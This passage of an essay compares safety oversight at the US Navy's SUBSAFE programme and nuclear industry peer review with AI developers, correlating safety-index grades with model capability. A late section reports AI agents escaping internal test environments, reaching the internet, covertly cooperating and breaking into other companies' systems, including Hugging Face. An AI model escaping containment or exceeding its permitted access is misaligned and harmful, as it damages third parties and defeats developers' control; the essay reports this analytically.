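Shipyards and suppliers have to provide what the Navy calls objective quality evidence for every part that SUBSAFE covers. This means measurements or test records that somebody else can check. An experienced welder's assurance that a joint is sound isn't enough. If a record is missing, the Navy treats the part as unproven even if it looks perfect.

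Three groups share control. A programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, an independent engineering authority decides which designs and repairs are acceptable, and a safety office checks that everyone has followed the rules. The manager can choose only among options that the engineers have approved. A submarine needs its certificate before it can begin sea trials or dive without restrictions, so a missing document can delay a vessel worth billions of dollars. Auditors regularly visit the shipyards, and shipyard staff help audit headquarters.

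Under SUBSAFE, a bad joint holds up the shipyard's work at once, before it can cause a disaster. Without the program, the same joint might cost the shipyard nothing for years.

The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. It has lost only one since, the USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which did not have full SUBSAFE certification. At the earlier rate, it would have lost about 20 since 1963.

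That comparison overstates the programme's effect, because many of the early losses involved primitive submarines. Between the end of the Second World War and the start of SUBSAFE, the Navy lost three submarines in about 18 years. One sank after a battery explosion and another after a collision, and SUBSAFE probably would not have prevented either. The third was *Thresher*. At a rate of one such loss every 18 years, the Navy would have lost three or four submarines since 1963. It has lost no certified submarines, which is still impressive, but better technology and training probably explain part of that record.

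SUBSAFE also depends on honest records. In 2021, Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, pleaded guilty to fraud. She had falsified strength tests on steel castings for Navy submarines for more than 30 years, and the auditors missed it for decades. She told investigators that she had changed some results because she thought it was "stupid" of the Navy to require tests at −100°F (−73°C). The Navy said it had taken steps to keep the affected submarines safe. None had sunk, perhaps because the design left enough margin for weaker steel.

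### Nuclear operators as one another's inspectors

The March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had a precedent at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, but the Three Mile Island operators didn't know about it. At both plants, the same type of relief valve stuck open and operators cut back the emergency cooling. The Davis-Besse operators found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and their reactor was running at low power, so there was no serious damage. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors urged it to warn other plants, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island.

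American nuclear companies founded INPO, their peer-review body, nine months after the accident, partly to make sure such warnings would reach every plant. INPO collects reports of equipment failures and mistakes, works out which ones matter to other plants, and checks whether those plants have acted on them. A company can therefore learn from many more near misses than its own reactors produce.

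INPO also sends a team to each plant about every two years, usually for two weeks. The team includes experienced staff from other companies, who watch the operators at work, examine maintenance and training, and interview people at all levels. They are harder to fool than most outsiders because they do the same jobs at their own companies. INPO then gives the plant a score from 1 (best) to 5.

Only the plant's owner and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a reactor, so INPO relies on peer pressure and money. It shares the scores with the heads of the other nuclear companies, and poor scores can raise a plant's insurance premiums.

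*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, explains why rival nuclear companies agreed to this. After Three Mile Island, they believed that another serious accident at any plant could bring public anger and new restrictions on all of them. A well-run company would therefore suffer from a badly run company's accident, so it had good reason to want that company to improve.

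At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure from INPO worked much better once a regulator had used its power. INPO criticised the plant for years, but managers made too few changes. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left.

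The industry's performance improved under INPO. Automatic emergency shutdowns per reactor fell from about seven a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the 2000s. Over the same period, American reactors' output rose from less than 60% of the maximum possible to about 90%. Safety and competence rose together, as they tended to across plants in the survey by Morrow and colleagues. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after 1979, and changes of ownership later gave many plants a stronger financial reason to keep running, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

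Neither body prevented a serious near miss at Davis-Besse in 2002. Leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the high-pressure water. Workers had seen signs of the leak for years, and managers had put off a thorough inspection. The plant was producing power normally, so the usual indicators of poor management showed little sign of the danger.

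INPO's approach is also difficult to copy. Unlike carmakers, nuclear companies rarely compete for the same customers, so they lose little by showing one another their mistakes. In an industry where companies would gain customers from a rival's accident, they would have less reason to help prevent it. Nuclear companies also keep the detailed reports confidential, which encourages candour but prevents the public from checking whether the reviewers are too lenient.

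## The evidence from AI companies

AI companies have no counterpart to INPO's inspections of nuclear plants. One of the most thorough comparisons of their safety practices is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit outside the industry that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The Summer 2026 edition grades nine leading developers on evidence from before 3 June 2026.

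The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators from company documents, research papers, test results and news reports, and sent each company a 35-question survey. They sorted the indicators into six domains: how a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, how much harm its products do now, its written safety framework, its plans for extreme risks, its governance, and how openly it shares information. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the domains closest to their fields. The institute averaged the grades in each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall score. An A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0.

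The scores mostly reflect what companies publish and do in public. The Future of Life Institute warns that this approach "may undervalue" safety culture, which is hard to observe from outside. A company's culture can also fall well short of its policies. The institute considers the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but says the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The overall score is therefore only a rough guide to how much weight a company gives safety internally.

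### Safety scores beside model scores

The best available measure of engineering competence is how capable each company's models are. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many standard tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) are roughly eight points apart on this scale.

A second measure comes from Arena, a website where people compare models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into chess-style ratings. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives ratings from March 2026.

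The table shows each company's best ECI score in data that run to 28 May 2026, six days before the safety index's cut-off.

| Company | Safety score | Best ECI score | Arena rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 156.2 (3rd) | 1,503 (1st) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 159.4 (1st) | 1,481 (4th) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | 156.6 (2nd) | 1,494 (3rd) |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | 155.1 (4th) | 1,335 (9th) |
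| Z.ai | 0.88 (D−) | 149.9 (7th) | 1,454 (5th) |
| Alibaba | 0.87 (D−) | 150.2 (6th) | 1,449 (6th) |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | 154.3 (5th) | 1,495 (2nd) |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | 146.5 (8th) | 1,424 (7th) |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | 135.4 (9th) | 1,416 (8th) |

A rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, on the same scale as an ordinary correlation. It suits these data because Mistral's ECI score is so low that it would dominate an ordinary correlation. To calculate it, take the difference *d* between each company's places in the two rankings, square the differences and add them up. With *n* companies:

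rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n*³ − *n*)

Anthropic ranks first for safety and third on the ECI, which adds 4 to the sum of squared rank differences. OpenAI and Google DeepMind add 1 each, Z.ai and xAI add 4 each, and the other four companies rank the same on both. The sum is 14, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 14) ÷ 720 = 0.88. If the rankings were unrelated, agreement this close would occur less than 1% of the time.

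That is far stronger than the links in the nuclear survey, and it is what Pinker and LeCun would expect. But the figure depends heavily on which companies and measures go into it:

| Comparison | Companies | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety score and ECI | All nine | 0.88 |
| Safety score and ECI | Six highest for safety | 0.77 |
| Safety score and ECI | Five American companies | 0.70 |
| Safety score and ECI | Three highest for safety | −0.50 |
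| Safety score and Arena rating | All nine | 0.53 |
| Safety score and Arena rating | All except Meta | 0.74 |
| Safety score and Arena rating | Six in Stanford HAI's headline figures | 0.60 |

The link between capability and safety weakens as the comparison narrows to the leading companies. The correlation of −0.50 could easily be chance, since three companies are far too few to show that more capable leaders are less careful. But the table gives little reason to assume that the most capable company will also be the safest. OpenAI was the most capable company on the ECI, while Anthropic, which had the best safety score, was the most capable on Arena.

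### How firm the rankings are

Differences between the top models are small. Epoch AI gives a range of uncertainty for each ECI score, and the ranges for the top seven companies all overlap. Reordering only the top five companies could put the correlation for all nine anywhere from 0.47 to 0.93.

Missing scores could also change the correlation. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, but Epoch AI had not given it an ECI score, so the table uses a DeepSeek model from December 2025. If V4 Pro scored higher than the best models from Alibaba and Z.ai, the correlation would fall to 0.80. Mistral's score comes from a model that was already a year old.

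A careful company may also look less capable than it is because it holds back its best model. In early 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. Mythos has no score in Epoch AI's data. If Mythos had been scored and had put Anthropic first, the correlation would have risen to 0.93.

The lower Arena figures come mainly from xAI and Meta. xAI has a failing safety grade but ranks second with users, while Meta ranks fourth for safety and last with users. Meta's rating is out of date because Stanford HAI exported the data before Meta released Muse Spark, a much stronger model, in April.

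xAI's place deserves more weight, though second place sounds more impressive than it is. The top four companies were within 22 points of one another. Under the usual chess formula, a 22-point lead means that people would prefer the higher-rated model about 53% of the time.

Arena also measures how much people like an answer, which is only part of what makes a model capable. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that companies can improve their ratings by adapting models to the platform. But xAI's strength isn't limited to Arena, since it also came fifth on the ECI, ahead of all three Chinese companies and Mistral.

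### How far behind the low scorers are

A reckless company needn't be the best to be dangerous, so how far it trails the leaders matters more than its rank.

The dates in Epoch AI's data allow a rough estimate of that distance. The estimate compares the release date of each company's highest-scoring model with the date when any company first released a model that scored at least as high.

| Company | Safety grade | Date of its best-scoring model | First model to score as high | Delay |
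|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | D− | April 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5 | 8 months |
| Alibaba | D− | April 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro | 6½ months |
| xAI | F | February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 days |
| DeepSeek | F | December 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 7½ months |
| Mistral | F | May 2025 | OpenAI's o1-preview | 8 months |

So the five companies with the lowest safety grades were each at most about eight months behind when they released their best-scoring models. xAI was barely behind, although small errors in the scores could change that estimate by weeks or months.

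The true gaps may be larger. The leaders have models they haven't released, and Mistral may have fallen further behind since 2025. Epoch AI also notes that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. Their developers may have tuned them more aggressively to the public tests. DeepSeek and Z.ai both release open-weight models.

Companies with poor or failing safety grades are still competent enough to matter. If the leaders had stopped in spring 2026, these companies might have caught up within a year, though it could have taken longer if they depend on the leaders' ideas and products for some of their progress.

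### What else could link the two scores

The comparison covers only successful companies. The Future of Life Institute chose them partly by their Arena rankings, so selection effects can create or hide a correlation here too. Even among these nine, a shared safety culture is only one possible explanation for the pattern.

When a company publishes more, reviewers have more to give it credit for. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and one of those is whether the company answered the institute's survey. The five companies that answered took the top five places. If answering had nothing to do with the score, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. xAI skipped the survey for the first time since the index began, and it fell from fourth place to seventh.

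Careful companies may be more willing to answer. Using only the grades for current harms reduces the effect of disclosure, because several indicators in that domain are independent safety tests of the models. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C− in that domain, Meta got a D−, and xAI and Mistral failed. These grades have a rank correlation of about 0.70 with the ECI, compared with 0.88 for the overall scores. The domain also covers companies' military work and their response to incidents, so the grades don't measure only how models behave.

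Secrecy could instead make the link look weaker than it is. Stanford HAI reports that the most capable models are now among the least transparent. If reviewers can't see good safety work inside a leading company, its safety score will be too low.

A Future of Life Institute reviewer who already thought of Anthropic as careful, or xAI as reckless, may have interpreted unclear evidence to fit that opinion. The institute doesn't mention hiding the companies' names from reviewers, which would have been difficult because much of the evidence consists of well-known documents. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how far the seven reviewers agreed.

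A rich company can afford both a large safety team and the hardware to train a powerful model. Wealth could therefore make the two scores rise together even if managers at rich companies cared no more about safety than managers elsewhere. But money doesn't guarantee a good safety score. xAI has trained some of its models with enormous amounts of computing power, yet the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

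**Models as a measure of skill.** Companies differ greatly in how much computing power they use. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 100 times as much to train Grok 3 as DeepSeek used to train R1. The two models came out within a month of each other in early 2025 and had nearly the same ECI scores, 139.2 and 139.9.

If engineering competence means getting a lot out of limited hardware, DeepSeek's team looks exceptionally good, yet the company has a failing safety grade. These computing estimates are uncertain, and R1 is one of the open-weight models whose public test results may overstate their ability. Still, a ranking by efficiency could differ considerably from the ECI ranking. Nobody seems to have a good enough measure of engineers' skill at all nine companies to repeat the comparison.

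### Weaker pledges as models improved

The index also gives some evidence about whether companies become safer as their engineering improves. Between spring 2025 and spring 2026, the best ECI scores rose by 12 or 13 points at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and by 22 points at Meta. If greater competence leads to more caution, their safety practices should also have improved.

Several companies published fuller safety frameworks, and Anthropic's includes a commitment to outside audits. But all four companies weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to specified levels of danger. Anthropic did so in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will require as its models become more capable.

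Grades across the industry also fell more often than they rose. Eight of the nine companies had a grade from the previous edition, in winter 2025. Since then, the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek have fallen, Meta's has risen, and the other three have stayed the same. The grading standard may have changed slightly, because the new edition adds two indicators, on safety incidents and military work, and has one new reviewer.

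Several companies explained their weaker pledges by saying that their actions will depend on what their competitors do. This fits the race models, in which a team with a small lead could lose it by taking many precautions. It is also a version of the familiar objection that slowing down leaves the field to reckless rivals.

A rival's progress is not evidence that a company's own model has become less dangerous. If a company loosens a danger threshold because others are catching up, rather than because new research shows the threshold was too strict, it is accepting more risk without having learned anything about safety.

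The original pledges may also have been weaker evidence of caution than they seemed. Promising to stop at a distant threshold costs a company nothing until its models get close, so it doesn't show whether managers would stop once doing so became expensive. Decisions that cost money are better evidence. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract in 2026 because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It also kept Mythos from general release. However, the safety reviewers criticised some of its other military work.

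In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the development of the most advanced models, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that these statements come with demanding conditions, because several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time under identical terms that others could verify. No company promised to pause first, and the proposals don't define what would start or end a pause.

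Reviewers disagree with the companies about how much credit this deserves. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and one of the seven reviewers, says in the Future of Life Institute's summary that "the capabilities race has become more extreme". David Krueger, another reviewer, welcomes the chief executives' gestures towards a pause but thinks they still aren't telling the public how urgent the risk is.

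### Employees' doubts about unreleased models

In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates had spoken to the news site Axios. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

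OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make the model safe.

These accounts come closer to describing safety climate than anything in the index, because they report what employees think. But they are not a survey, and the people who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. Two dozen sources also can't show how common a view is in two large companies.

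Even a proper survey would be hard to interpret. Staff who raise doubts about a product may be showing the questioning attitude that nuclear operators try to encourage, and a company where nobody worried about such models would be more alarming. But people who trust their managers to act on a warning have less reason to take it to a reporter. Whether these doubts reflect well on the companies depends largely on what managers do about them.

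### AI agents that left their test environments

A few months earlier, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) had escaped from internal environments that were supposed to be secure. Agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet and broke into other companies' systems, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*.

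In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes this as the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found from its models. A highly capable research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible. OpenAI first treated the attack as a security problem. It later concluded that the models had used methods their developers didn't want while trying to solve hard tasks.

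OpenAI published a technical report in August. An accompanying paper, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), sets out steps to improve security, monitoring and alignment (getting models to act as their developers intend).

OpenAI and Anthropic have the two best safety scores in the index, which used evidence from before the Hugging Face attack. The incidents don't show that the ranking was wrong, but they do show that a company can be more careful than its rivals and still lose control of its own systems. The two companies also have some of the most capable models, so they may face dangers that companies with weaker models haven't faced yet.

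Other companies may have had similar incidents without reporting them. A company with poor monitoring may not notice when an agent leaves its test environment, and one that notices may not tell anyone. A count of published incidents could therefore make the most watchful companies look the most dangerous. A fair comparison would require the same monitoring and reporting rules at every company.

The attack on Hugging Face was more than a near miss, because it affected another company, but it was short of a catastrophe. It gave OpenAI a chance to learn from a failure while the damage was limited. OpenAI published an account within about six weeks, which compares well with the 20 months NASA took over Starliner. The account will be most useful if OpenAI also fixes the weaknesses that let the agents out, before its next models are capable enough to find others.

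### Safer than rivals and safe enough

The Future of Life Institute asked its reviewers to grade companies against fixed standards rather than against one another. The highest overall grade was a C+. In existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that is at least as capable as people, Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies failed.

Some of the reviewers' complaints are about who can stop a product. At OpenAI, leaders can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which internal body could halt a release without senior executives' agreement. The two companies, ranked second and third for safety in the index, lack a basic protection by the standard of the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which has an independent engineering authority.

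The reviewers' views on how dangerous AI is affect the absolute grades more than the ranking. As Axios notes, the institute has long called for strong action against catastrophic risks, and several of its reviewers share that concern. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely might consider Anthropic's precautions adequate and still agree that they are better than xAI's.

Mistral disputes its ranking too. It told Axios that the index penalises open models, which outsiders can examine and whose users can add whatever safety controls they need. The objection has some merit, because one indicator measures whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards, which is very hard once anyone can download the model. But openness doesn't explain Mistral's lack of a published safety framework.

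When several companies are building dangerous systems, the total risk depends on all of them, not just the safest. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one company has a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a year and two rivals each have a 10% chance. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 21%. Eliminating the safest company's risk would lower this only to 19%, while reducing each rival's risk to 2% would lower it to about 6%.
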